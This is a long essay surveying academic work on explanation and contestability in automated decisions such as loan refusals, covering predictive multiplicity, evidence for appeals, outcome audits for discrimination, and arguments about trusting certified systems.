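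This might not help the refused applicant much. If a 58% chance of repayment really was too low, she may no longer have a personal complaint. It is also unclear whether a private lender governs her in Lazar's sense or merely has power over her. But Lazar includes due process among the conditions of legitimacy, so that people can see the evidence and reasons behind a decision against them and defend themselves. If the lender has to meet that condition, she could demand to see her file.

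Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, wants governments to justify their systems to the public by standards that people have settled politically. She is wary of individual guidance, even when it works. Suppose a child-protection system told parents what they must do to get their child back, such as moving house or starting mental health treatment. They would have little choice but to obey, perhaps without understanding how the change would help. The guidance would give them a way to recover their child, but it would also give the state more control over their private lives. This is mainly a problem for counterfactual explanations. It is less of a problem for Vredenburgh's version, because the parents would also receive the rule and the reasons for it, and could dispute both.

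Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, focus more on the individual. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. Some of these duties are epistemic (about knowledge and belief) and others are practical. Using automated systems sometimes violates these duties, which is a weighty reason against using opaque ones. The applicant might therefore argue that the lender never properly considered her permanent contract, because the lender's form had no place for it. If so, the lender wronged her before she asked for any explanation, and it would need to look at her case again, because an explanation alone would not put that right.

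The applicant and the lender may still disagree about what counts as a good reason. Under ascertainable fairness, the answer depends partly on whether she is convinced. An alternative is public reason, which requires a justification to rest on principles that all reasonable people could share. John Rawls and other political philosophers developed the idea for the laws of a society whose members disagree about religion and morality. The lender could not defend a ban on loans to unmarried couples by citing its founder's faith, but it could appeal to equal treatment or to widely accepted evidence about defaults. The applicant would have to meet the same standard, so she could not demand the return of an unfair advantage her group once had.

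Public reason can apply to the design of a system or to a dispute over one refusal. It is more demanding than Vredenburgh's view, which requires the lender to give only the rule and some reasons for it, and these need not be reasons that every citizen should find acceptable. But it is probably better at excluding bad reasons than at choosing between respectable ones. Reasonable people disagree about whether a lender may hold a statistical pattern against a person who has a permanent contract and has never missed a payment. The applicant and the lender could both argue from shared principles and still not settle whether her occupation may count against her.

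### Whether people can use the reasons

Grote and Paulo objected in 2025 that laypeople cannot use such explanations. Vredenburgh had already considered a version of this problem. A simple explanation may leave out what mattered in the decision, while an accurate one may be too complex for anyone who cannot afford an expert. The lender could tailor its explanation to each applicant, but it would have to collect extensive data about her and record every decision in minute detail, which would cost too much.

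Vredenburgh proposes that the lender describe its rules at a high level and that experts help people use the description. When a model is too complex to describe directly, computer scientists can build a simpler one with explicit rules and test whether it gives the same answers on new cases. The lender would still make its decisions with the complex model but would explain them with the simpler one.

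Indiana's trial of automated decisions on welfare eligibility shows why people need experts. People received letters refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Before the trial, they could have called a caseworker and learned that they had missed a signature or a document. State Senator Vi Simpson said, "Now they don't have anyone to call." A caseworker can explain a decision and sometimes argue on the person's behalf.

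Vredenburgh thinks such help is affordable because an adviser mostly needs to know how the institution works, and can use that knowledge to help many clients. An adviser can also see patterns that no single client could. If twenty home care aides came to the same adviser after the same lender refused them, the adviser might suspect the rule on occupations long before any of them did.

This is a good answer for people who do not understand the explanation. But the applicant may not need much translated, since most people can follow the claim that irregular hours lead to defaults. She will find it much harder to judge whether the claim is true, and whether it holds for people with permanent contracts. An adviser with access to the lender's evidence could help her, but she would largely have to take the adviser's word.

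Her adviser therefore needs to be independent. Pamuk warns that technical transparency gives power to AI experts, many from private companies, who can evaluate or obscure a model's details and are accountable to nobody. The warning applies less to an adviser who discusses rules and reasons than to one who interprets a model's parameters. But Vredenburgh requires decision-makers to provide access to experts, and an adviser paid by the lender has a conflict of interest. Where a system distributes benefits, Vredenburgh would let AI systems answer people's questions and reserve human advisers for appeals. That has become much more practical since 2022, but a chatbot supplied by the lender would raise the same conflict of interest.

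Experts also cannot help much if the explanation is wrong. If the lender's simpler model agrees with the real one on 95% of applications, it would give the wrong result for 50 of the 1,000 applicants. These mistakes would probably be most common near the threshold, and the applicant is only two percentage points below it. Her adviser might help her argue against a rule that had not produced her refusal. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts more generally that people can get the explanations they want from automated systems.

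Vredenburgh accepts that simplified explanations can create an illusion of understanding, and argues that the response should depend on what is at stake. If a system imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, the institution must not use it unless those people have a chance to understand how to comply with its rules. If a system distributes benefits, more abstract explanations are acceptable as long as everyone is equally well placed to use them. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement when discussing American law, so a lender whose experts could not describe its rules accurately might have to replace its model, even with one that predicted defaults less well.

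Lazar instead requires only that an explanation be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen, even if it does not suit everyone's abilities. This may be enough for public scrutiny, because journalists or campaigners can complain on behalf of others. But an applicant who reads poorly and has to challenge her own refusal would still need the adviser.

Even with a good adviser, people need a way to appeal. Vredenburgh describes the right to explanation as one of a set of rights that depend on each other. People can't use an explanation to overturn a decision without an appeals process, and they can't use an appeals process well if they don't know whether they have a case. Sometimes Vredenburgh would rather reduce the need for self-advocacy by giving people more ways to get what they need, so that less depends on any one decision.

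## The view that people are owed evidence that the decision was wrong

An appeals process needs some standard for deciding which appeals succeed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, propose that a lender should reverse a refusal when the applicant can show it was a mistake by the lender's own standards. They argue that the usual explanations of automated decisions cannot show this, so people should get other evidence. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are also pessimistic about the most popular kind of explanation, but they ask for less evidence, only enough to have a decision reviewed. Both papers focus on whether the system made a mistake about one person, and largely set aside whether the lender should be using such a system at all.

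### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben and colleagues start with the decision a lender would make if it knew the one fact it cares about, whether the applicant will repay. This normatively correct decision is to approve those who would repay and refuse those who would default. "Normative" refers only to the lender's own principles, which need not be good ones.

The lender can't know who will repay, so it relies on probabilities and accepts some mistakes. The epistemically correct decision is to approve an applicant if her true probability of repaying, given the features the lender looks at, meets the lender's threshold. If 63% of people with her income, debts and occupation actually repay, and the threshold is 60%, then approving her is epistemically correct.

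The lender doesn't know the true probability either, so it relies on a model's estimate, calculated from the data it has on file. Let y be 1 if she would repay and 0 if not, x her true features, p(x) the true probability that she would repay given those features, and t the threshold. The normatively correct decision is to approve if y = 1. The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > t. The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > t, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file.

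The invented lender's 40 refusals of good borrowers in group B were all normatively incorrect, but they could all have been epistemically correct, because many people with a 58% chance of repaying do repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability from these definitions. The table lists them from the strongest ground for reversing a refusal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | What could show it |
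|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Overruling evidence, meaning facts the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused someone whose features warranted approval | Incorrect data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender decides wrongly about some similar person | A counterfactual explanation or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
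| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate is off for some similar person, perhaps without affecting any decision | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Only the top two levels concern the applicant's own case. Nearly every model makes errors about some people, so an error about a similar person is a poor reason to reverse the decision to refuse her application.

### What ordinary explanations can show

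Many researchers expect explanations to help people contest decisions. In their view, an applicant can compare the explanation with her common sense, and a conflict between the two reveals a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues ask how much she could prove this way if her common sense were right.

They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of questions, on a public data set of 1,000 German credit cases. The tree refused one applicant's request for a loan of 1,344, but a counterfactual explanation showed that it would have approved the same person for 1,382. This conflicts with the rule of thumb that very similar people should receive the same decision.

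They also used LIME, a method that makes many small changes to a person's data, records how the model's estimate changes, and fits a simple formula with a weight for each feature. For the same applicant, LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight, as if borrowing more made repayment more likely. An Anchor is a set of conditions that nearly always leads to the same decision in similar cases, whatever else changes. In a simpler tree, all 83 training cases with certain kinds of checking account and a loan term of more than 31 months led to refusal. An applicant who met both conditions but had large savings might think her savings should have been enough.

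An invented example in the paper shows that these conflicts may prove little, even though they look damning. Suppose each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. A badly built model doubles every score up to 0.5, but for scores above that, its estimate falls steadily from 1 to 0. It therefore approves people who score between 0.25 and 0.75.

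The model refuses an applicant who scores 0.20, and she learns from a counterfactual explanation that it would have approved her at 0.26. (Freiesleben and colleagues use 0.25, which falls exactly on the boundary.) She is right that the two cases deserve the same decision, but both should be refused because neither person has even a 30% chance of repaying, so the model's mistake is approving the one at 0.26.

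LIME can reveal even less about whether a decision was wrong. The model correctly approves loans for everyone who scores between 0.5 and 0.7, although its estimates near 0.60 are badly wrong, for example 0.90 for someone whose true chance is 0.55. Near 0.60, the estimate also falls as the score rises. LIME would correctly report this fall, but it doesn't lead to any wrong decisions.

The argument is weaker for Anchors. If savings above some level are sufficient for approval, and the applicant has that much, then her own refusal was wrong, not just some decision near it. The paper's counterexample does not rule this out, because the person in it scores 0.55 and the rule of thumb covers only scores below 0.5. However, the applicant could make this argument without the Anchor. She would need to know a rule that holds without exception, and few people know one about credit.

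### When equally good models disagree

Model builders make many choices that the data do not determine. Some rest on knowledge of the subject and others on convention. A few are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that controls the randomized parts of training. Different choices can lead to models that are about equally accurate overall but give the same person different decisions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give incompatible accounts of one crime.

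Suppose the lender could have built 100 equally good models, of which 62 would refuse the applicant and 38 would approve her. Given her data, one of the two decisions is epistemically correct, though nobody knows which. If approval is correct, 62 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 38 are. At least 38 of the 100 are therefore wrong, so the estimated lower bound on the error rate is 0.38. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general result by considering the same two cases. They add that small samples of models make the estimate too low on average. If the true figure were 0.38 and the lender compared only two models, the estimate would average about 0.24.

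This is a lower bound on the error rate across the hundred models. A lender that picked one of them at random would have at least a 38% chance of deciding wrongly about her. But the lender has already picked a model, and that model refused her. If she should have been refused, the lender's decision was correct, and only models it never used were wrong about her. She cannot tell from the bound whether her refusal was wrong.

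The bound would also be 0.38 if 62 models approved her and only 38, including the lender's, refused, but she would then have a much better case. It would be the same for an applicant whom the lender had approved on a split vote, and who would be unlikely to want the decision reversed. Because the bound is the smaller of two shares, it can never exceed one half, so it cannot show by itself that a decision is more likely wrong than right. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the point that multiplicity is about whether a prediction could have been different, regardless of whether it is correct.

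Freiesleben and colleagues nevertheless list predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal. They argue that equally good models are equally credible, so a lender cannot prefer its own without good reason to think it better. This is a fair criticism of relying on one model, but the lender could instead use the majority decision of all hundred models, which would refuse the applicant by 62 to 38. If the models do better than chance on people like her, that split is mild evidence that the refusal was right.

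A bound of 0.38 is still a good reason to review her case, and the right kind of review depends on why the models disagree. If their estimates of her chance of repaying all fall between 57% and 62%, she is a borderline applicant. The invented lender breaks even at 60%, so it has little to lose by approving her. If the estimates run from 30% to 90%, the lender knows very little about her, and someone should find out more before deciding.

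*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026), which Meding also co-wrote, recommends that organizations check how much equally good models disagree about each person and involve a human where the disagreement is high. It does not go as far as recommending that organizations reverse the decision.

### How often models disagree

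Frohnapfel and colleagues measured disagreement on data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For one simple kind of decision tree, they used an algorithm that can list every tree that performs nearly as well as the best. It found more than two million such trees, which gave conflicting predictions for about 52% of the people. A method that requires less computation, using only 500 trees, gave a figure of 48%. Both figures count anyone for whom even one tree disagreed with the rest, so they don't show how many cases were as evenly split as 62 to 38.

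The result also depends on how the developer builds the set of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which half the cases had outcomes decided by a coin toss. They first trained 10,000 models on one fixed sample, and the models disagreed far less than the true level. Training 200 models on varied resamples of the data instead brought the disagreement close to that level. A lender that wanted to report low disagreement could therefore keep its training data fixed.

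*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) compared up to 20 models on each of nine public credit data sets, ranging from 1,000 to 251,503 cases. On average, the models disagreed with the best one 6.2% of the time for people with the more common outcome and 13.8% of the time for those with the rarer one, typically default. Near the threshold, disagreement rose to between 50% and 80%. The refused applicant was two points below her lender's threshold, which puts her in the region where the choice of model matters most.

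Some of this disagreement is avoidable. Cavus found that one standard method of adjusting a model's estimates to match observed outcomes lowered the averages to 2.1% and 8.4%, though such adjustments increased disagreement on two small data sets. Cavus also warns that a developer could choose among equally good models to get a particular result for a particular person and still pass an overall audit. This is a good reason to require, as Freiesleben and colleagues do, that the set of models be a random sample, built without regard to the person's data.

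Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement between models when they studied a tool in real use, RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 similarly accurate models from records of about 17,500 releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of these people, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. Singh and Castillo suggest that the models agreed more than in earlier research partly because each had to keep error rates similar across groups and lower the risk score when a prisoner made progress.

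For the remaining 30%, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal" because prisoners get the benefit of a successful objection without having to make one. Compared with their basic model, the policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged as reoffenders from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

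A lender with an equivalent policy would approve anyone whom at least one model approves. Singh and Castillo defend their policy partly on the principle that doubt should favor the accused. That principle is much less persuasive for loans, because a refusal is not a punishment and an approval that ends in default also hurts the borrower. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, instead correct the models to reduce their disagreement, while weighing this against accuracy. That could make the decision about an applicant less arbitrary without making it more favorable.

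### Mistakes in the file

A person has a simpler argument when the data about her are incorrect. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to show the applicant the data it used about her and to give her what-if access, meaning she can enter a limited number of alternative values and see the model's estimates. If she proves that the data on file are wrong, and the model would approve her on the correct data, the refusal was epistemically incorrect.

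This argument assumes that the model is right. It is hard for the lender to resist, because denying that assumption would cast doubt on a system the lender uses every day. But she would be relying on the model here and attacking it when she argues from multiplicity. She can still make both arguments, as lawyers often do, by saying that she should get the loan even if the model is sound.

The argument fails in her case for another reason, because her estimate stays just below the threshold even without the stranger's two inquiries. The lender should still rerun any comparison of models on the corrected data, since the bound relies on accurate data. If a hundred models used the same faulty file, they could all produce the same wrong result for her.

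### Evidence the model never saw

Overruling evidence consists of facts that are not in the model's fixed list of features but would change the decision if the lender considered them. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student whom a professor accuses of cheating. She produces early drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history, which a reasonable professor would consider. Similarly, the loan applicant could produce her permanent contract.

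The argument rests on the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated this principle in 1947. Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that a lender with ideal models would make no more normatively incorrect decisions, on average, if it used additional features than if it ignored them.

The proof works only if the threshold is 50%. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $1,500 on each default, so its threshold is a 60% chance of repayment. If 200 applicants each have a 61% chance of repaying, it approves them all, and 78 default. Extra evidence then divides them into 100 people with a 59% chance and 100 with a 63% chance. The lender refuses the first group, of whom 59 would have repaid, and approves the second, of whom 37 default. It now makes 96 wrong decisions instead of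 78, but its profit rises from $5,000 to $7,500. Extra evidence therefore helps the lender by its own measure of cost, but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people wrongly refused.

In practice it is hard to show that a piece of evidence is overruling. The lender has no model that includes permanent contracts, so neither side can calculate how much the applicant's contract should count. What-if access does not help, because she cannot test a fact the model has no field for. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate, with the applicant explaining why the contract makes her likelier to repay. Applicants will also tend to submit only evidence that favors them, so she would mention the contract but perhaps not a rumor that her employer is about to close.

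Freiesleben and colleagues admit that providing this evidence could be expensive. A lender would have to train several models that each meet its standards, reveal something about how they work, and read whatever applicants send in. They reply that people cannot use a right to contest a decision without such evidence, and they think European law arguably already entitles people to it. They add that a lender unable to provide it perhaps should not automate the decision.

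### Enough evidence for a review

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" broadly, to include reviewing the decision, correcting it, or running the procedure again. They distinguish two standards of evidence. The triggering standard requires evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, while the overturn standard requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard.

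This distinction resolves much of the difficulty about the 0.38. A 62 to 38 split among equally good models is plausibly enough to trigger a review, but for the reasons given above it is not enough to overturn the decision. A counterfactual explanation that reveals an odd pattern near the applicant's case might sometimes also justify a review, even though it could not get her the loan.

Huang and Grote still doubt that counterfactual explanations usually give people what they need. They return to Kyle Behm, the jobseeker with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected after a personality test. The relevant counterfactual is that he would have been offered an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. If that were false, he could hardly blame the test for his rejections. Even if it was true, he also had to show that his illness caused the low score and was irrelevant to the work.

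Behm could point to reports from earlier jobs showing that his illness had not affected his performance. Another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual explanation might have no reports, or bad ones. Someone generating explanations automatically could not know which applicant the explanation would help.

Any decision also has many true counterfactuals. More work experience might have got Behm an interview too. A person who wants recourse needs to hear about features she can change, such as experience, while someone who suspects discrimination usually needs to know about features she can't change, such as race or age. One explanation will rarely serve both, and an employer that chooses which to provide can choose the one that doesn't point to discrimination.

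Checking every suspicious feature takes a lot of work because features can affect a decision in combination. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejects a woman who is not white. It would still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but it would interview her if she were a white man. Three yes-or-no features give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

Their other two cases do not involve discrimination. In one, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. He receives a counterfactual explanation that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of people, he can argue that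 he is probably among the 5% it gets wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues would call the diagnosis overruling evidence. But the case is less clear than Huang and Grote suggest, because thalassemia can also cause anemia and fatigue. Yaojun may have shown that the model's reasoning does not fit him while giving his doctor a better reason for the same prediction. Huang and Grote rightly say that using such evidence takes medical knowledge, and their example shows how easily the evidence could support the prediction instead.

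A bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the mistake if the bank told her the ratio had to be below a certain limit and she knew that hers already was. But the bank might just as easily tell her about a different factor. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask her to confirm the data it holds.

### A limited number of questions

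Huang and Grote propose that people choose the counterfactuals themselves. Each person could query the model a limited number of times, changing whichever features she suspects. This resembles the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want, but she could use it to look for discrimination as well as the effect of a data error. She could rely on any change that reverses the decision, even if a smaller change to another feature would also reverse it, provided that the rules forbid using the feature she changed and the effect is robust enough to justify a review.

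The limit on queries is meant to stop people from copying the model or inferring private information about the people in its training data. The unlimited test applications that Suárez Ferreira and colleagues propose would carry the risk of copying. But the limit also means that people must choose their queries carefully. With five queries, the loan applicant might use one to remove the two inquiries and another to change her occupation to office clerk. She would then have three left for age, sex, address and every combination of them.

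A person affected by a decision may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who knows every detail of her daily life but not which detail matters. They suggest giving people a model card, a short document about the model, extended to list the features it relies on most. They also adopt Vredenburgh's idea of expert help, in the form of case workers. Grote, however, had earlier joined Paulo in objecting to such explanations.

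Case workers cost money, and people who know more about the model can game it more easily. Huang and Grote expect this gaming to favor those who are already well off. They leave open how much of either drawback is tolerable. They defend their view by arguing that the alternatives, such as relying on independent institutions to check that models are safe, give individuals no role.

### Whose standards count

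Freiesleben and colleagues measure error by the decision-maker's own standards because most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant has to persuade the lender. A lender that wants to lend to people who will repay has reason to listen to evidence that the applicant will.

But this gives a person who rejects the lender's standards no grounds to challenge the decision. The loan applicant thinks her occupation should not count against her. The lender has recorded it correctly, it may well predict default, and the equally good models may all use it. In that case, the decision contains no error by the lender's standards, however unfair the practice is. She also could not show an error by arguing that a 60% threshold is too high, because the lender is free to choose how much risk it accepts.

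Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, and say they left those grounds out because fairness researchers already discuss them widely. They also accept that epistemic correctness is a problematic standard where the data reflect discrimination. If people in group B default more often because other lenders have charged them higher interest, a model that learns this pattern could be perfectly accurate, and its refusals would be epistemically correct.

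Huang and Grote's account is less restricted because they let the law and other outside norms determine which features are inadmissible. In one of their examples, an employer's system rejects Kenji but would have hired him if he either had one more year of experience or were white. They think the fact about race entitles him to demand that the employer revoke the decision. Under the definitions of Freiesleben and colleagues, he would have no case if race improved the system's predictions and the employer saw nothing wrong with using it.

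A lender can also describe its own standards in a way that suits it. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender is committed to lending to people who will repay, so every refusal of a good borrower is a mistake by its own standards. A lender committed only to profit would see the 40 good borrowers it refused in group B as an ordinary cost of business. It would have little reason to help them prove their cases if each review cost more than the loan would earn. Freiesleben and colleagues say their account fits situations where both sides want an accurate decision. They leave open who should supply the evidence, and who should mediate, when the two sides' interests conflict. Huang and Grote assume from the start that these interests conflict.

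## The view that outcome checks and independent audits protect people better

Huang and Grote object to leaving the checking of models to independent institutions, because the people affected would have no role. Other researchers think that may be acceptable. A refused applicant knows only her own case, usually can't interpret a model, and must dispute the decision in her own time. An auditor can examine thousands of decisions and prompt changes that help people who never complained. On this view, society should judge automated decisions mainly by their results.

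### What only a large sample can show

The best evidence for this view comes from research on discrimination. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) studied 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk a pedestrian they have stopped, by patting down the person's outer clothing, if they believe the person has a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. They found a weapon in only 1.7% of frisks.

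These gaps do not prove discrimination, because officers might have had better grounds to suspect people in some groups. Analysts usually account for this by comparing people who are alike in everything the officers recorded, such as the place, the suspected crime and any "furtive movements". In that comparison, officers were only 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white ones.

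Jung and colleagues argue that this method hides most of the problem. Furtive movements were correlated with race in the records but were a poor sign of a weapon. An analyst who compares only people with the same recorded movements treats a bad reason for a frisk as a good one. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias and illustrates it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the jobs. Comparing only workers with the same schooling would have made the racial gap look smaller, although the rule was causing it.

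Jung and colleagues' own method compares people who are equally risky. They use records of earlier frisks to estimate each person's risk, which is the probability that the person has a weapon given the information available to the officer. They then model the probability of a frisk as a constant for the person's group plus a multiple of that risk. The difference between two groups' constants is the part of the gap in frisk rates that risk does not account for. Compared with white pedestrians, it was about 15 percentage points for both Black and Hispanic pedestrians. This is larger than the raw gap because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were, on average, more likely to be armed.

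The risk estimates are imperfect because officers notice things they don't write down, and nobody knows whether the people they did not frisk had weapons. Jung and colleagues calculated how much such errors could matter and found that large gaps remained even if the estimates were wrong by an average of half the overall 1.7% rate.

No single pedestrian could have shown this. An officer could justify each frisk by pointing to a movement or a bulge. For every 100 Black pedestrians they stopped, officers frisked about 15 more than they would have frisked among 100 equally risky white pedestrians, but nobody can tell which 15 people those were.

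Jung and colleagues say that their method also applies to lending. Suppose the invented lender's model takes five percentage points off every home care aide's estimated chance of repaying, although aides repay as often as office clerks with similar finances. An aide with a 63% chance of repaying gets an estimate of 58% and is refused, while a similar clerk gets the loan. An analyst who compares aides only with other aides will find nothing wrong, because the model marks down aides in both groups. If the form doesn't ask for race, the analyst can't find the problem by changing an applicant's race on it either. But comparing people with the same chance of repaying will reveal a gap between the groups, because most aides belong to group B.

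Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that automation could make discrimination easier to prove than it has ever been. A loan officer may hide a prejudice or be unaware of it, and nobody can rerun the officer's decision with one fact changed. Investigators can do this with an algorithm, provided the law makes its owner keep the model and the data.

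### Other ways to get what explanations provide

Aggregate evidence doesn't help with a mistake about one person, but an explanation may not be the best remedy either. Karlan and Kugelberg distinguish several versions of a right to explanation. One covers a specific bureaucratic decision, another rests on public reason, and another calls for a higher-level account of a whole decision system. They argue that such rights are unnecessary, impossible to fulfil, or worse than some alternative at giving people what they want from them.

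The loan applicant could run into all of these problems. If the lender shows her the data it used, she can find the stranger's two inquiries without any explanation of the model. If the model is a large neural network, there may be no short, accurate explanation of why it gave her 58% rather than 61%. If the model marks down home care aides without good cause, an auditor with the repayment records is much more likely to discover this than she is.

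Karlan and Kugelberg claim that mistakes that only an explanation would reveal are "too rare and scattered" to support a right. This claim is hard to test because nobody will have a record of such mistakes where institutions don't give explanations.

How much rarity matters depends on how badly a mistake harms the person and how much the safeguard burdens everyone else. Wrongful convictions that only an appeal can reverse may be rare too, but few people would abolish appeals for that reason. Karlan and Kugelberg's argument is therefore strongest for a store card, weaker for a mortgage, and weakest for a prison sentence.

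### Asking a system for its reasons

Taylor doubts that automated systems can supply what people are asking for. In one of her examples, a lender refuses someone a mortgage and tells him that his lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. That may be enough if he only wants to know what to change, but he may also want to know why loan history counts. It may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may merely correlate with wealth, in which case using it could entrench existing inequality. The lender's explanation is true either way, so it doesn't give him the reason he needs to judge whether the refusal was fair.

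Taylor sees three obstacles to giving people the reasons for an automated decision. First, even experts may be unable to reliably identify which factors made the difference in a complex model's decision. Second, a system may not have reasons in the way a person has reasons for donating to a charity. Taylor compares asking a system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. Third, a right to such reasons would require institutions to disclose far more than anyone ever demanded of actuaries or bank managers.

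Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by what they do. If a system consistently favors the rich, that is enough to justify a political response, whether or not anyone can find out why it does so or prove a motive. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on the hostility women face rather than on what individual men feel.

The argument about reasons is weaker against Vredenburgh, who wants the institution to give the explanation. The lender chose to predict repayment, include occupation and set the threshold at 60%, and it can have reasons for all three choices. Taylor recognizes that a system might have reasons "by proxy" in this way, but answers that companies usually keep them secret. A law could change that practice. Taylor also grants that if a company became more open, people could reasonably ask for its reasons.

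Taylor leaves open how well information about outcomes can serve all the purposes of explanations. It is best for detecting unfairness and social harm, and less useful to someone who wants to plan.

### Trusting the people who check

People often rely on things they cannot check. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) gives the example of airline passengers, who trust the safety standards behind a plane they don't understand. (This is Brad Taylor, not the Elanor Taylor who wrote about reasons.) Suárez Ferreira and colleagues use a similar example of patients who take prescribed drugs without testing them.

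Dowding and Taylor start from the relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. A car owner hires a mechanic because the mechanic knows more about engines. If she insisted on checking every step, she might as well repair the car herself. People likewise use an algorithm because it can handle more information than they can, so insisting on following all its workings would defeat the purpose. They need a trustworthy evaluation of how well it works. Certifiers and regulators often give this as a pass or fail, which lets people choose sensibly without learning much about the product.

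This is a direct defense of the pass/fail result, but aviation experts understand planes, whereas nobody fully understands a large neural network. Dowding and Taylor propose testing the network from the outside. They cite an experiment in which two economists sent employers identical fictional resumes under different names. Applicants with stereotypically white names were 50% more likely to be invited to an interview than those with stereotypically Black names. The economists did not need to see inside any employer's hiring process. Researchers have used the same approach on algorithms and found, for instance, that commercial facial recognition software was less accurate for women and people with darker skin.

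However, Dowding and Taylor limit their argument to people who have some say in whether or how an algorithm is used, such as someone choosing a streaming service, and set aside harms to people who have none. The loan applicant is closer to the second group, since the lender picked the model. Dowding and Taylor expect much of the pressure for good evaluations to come from customers who will pay for them. In lending, that customer is usually the lender, which has some reason to prefer a lenient auditor. The argument would fit the applicant much better if she could choose among several banks that each had to publish independent test results.

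Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, traces the comparison with medicine to the philosopher Alex London, who pointed out in 2019 that doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they work. London argued that a hospital could harm its patients by choosing an explainable diagnostic system over a more accurate one, because some diseases would go undiagnosed.

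A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, though, while a lender's interests may conflict with an applicant's. The evidence also differs, because a drug trial compares patients who get the drug with patients who don't, whereas a lender sees only what happens to the people it approves. The lender could get closer to trial evidence by lending to a random sample of applicants below its threshold, but it would have to bear the extra defaults.

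Suárez Ferreira and colleagues reply that automated decisions lack the oversight that makes trust in medicine reasonable. This is still largely right for American loan applicants in late 2026. Some oversight now exists. New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring, relies partly on audits of outcomes, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems. But an American lender does not need a regulator to approve its credit model, as a drug company does for a drug. Federal oversight of lending has also weakened in one important respect, because the CFPB no longer uses disparate-impact statistics, the kind of evidence that Jung and colleagues' method produces, to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

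Trust can also be a reason to give explanations. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base a right to explanation on the trust between businesses and the people whose data they use. An applicant who gives a lender her financial records could say that she did so in good faith, and that the lender owes her an explanation of how it used them.

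### Accuracy and reasons that people can check

Cordasco and Véliz argue that good explanations may also make decisions worse. Their 2026 paper in the *Journal of Business Ethics* addresses Vredenburgh's case from informed self-advocacy. They say that an explanation helps people look after their interests only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it independently). In their view, both requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended decision environments", where the decision-maker cannot state the criteria in advance and has to discover them.

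Suppose a small company wants to hire its first head of design. The directors could list five criteria, score each candidate on them and publish the scores. Rejected candidates could then check the result, but the list might leave out something that turns out to matter, such as a background nobody had thought to reward. Or the directors could interview everyone and use their judgment. They might choose better, but their stated reasons would be harder to verify and might not be the real ones. A driving test doesn't have this problem, because the examiners can decide beforehand what a competent driver has to do.

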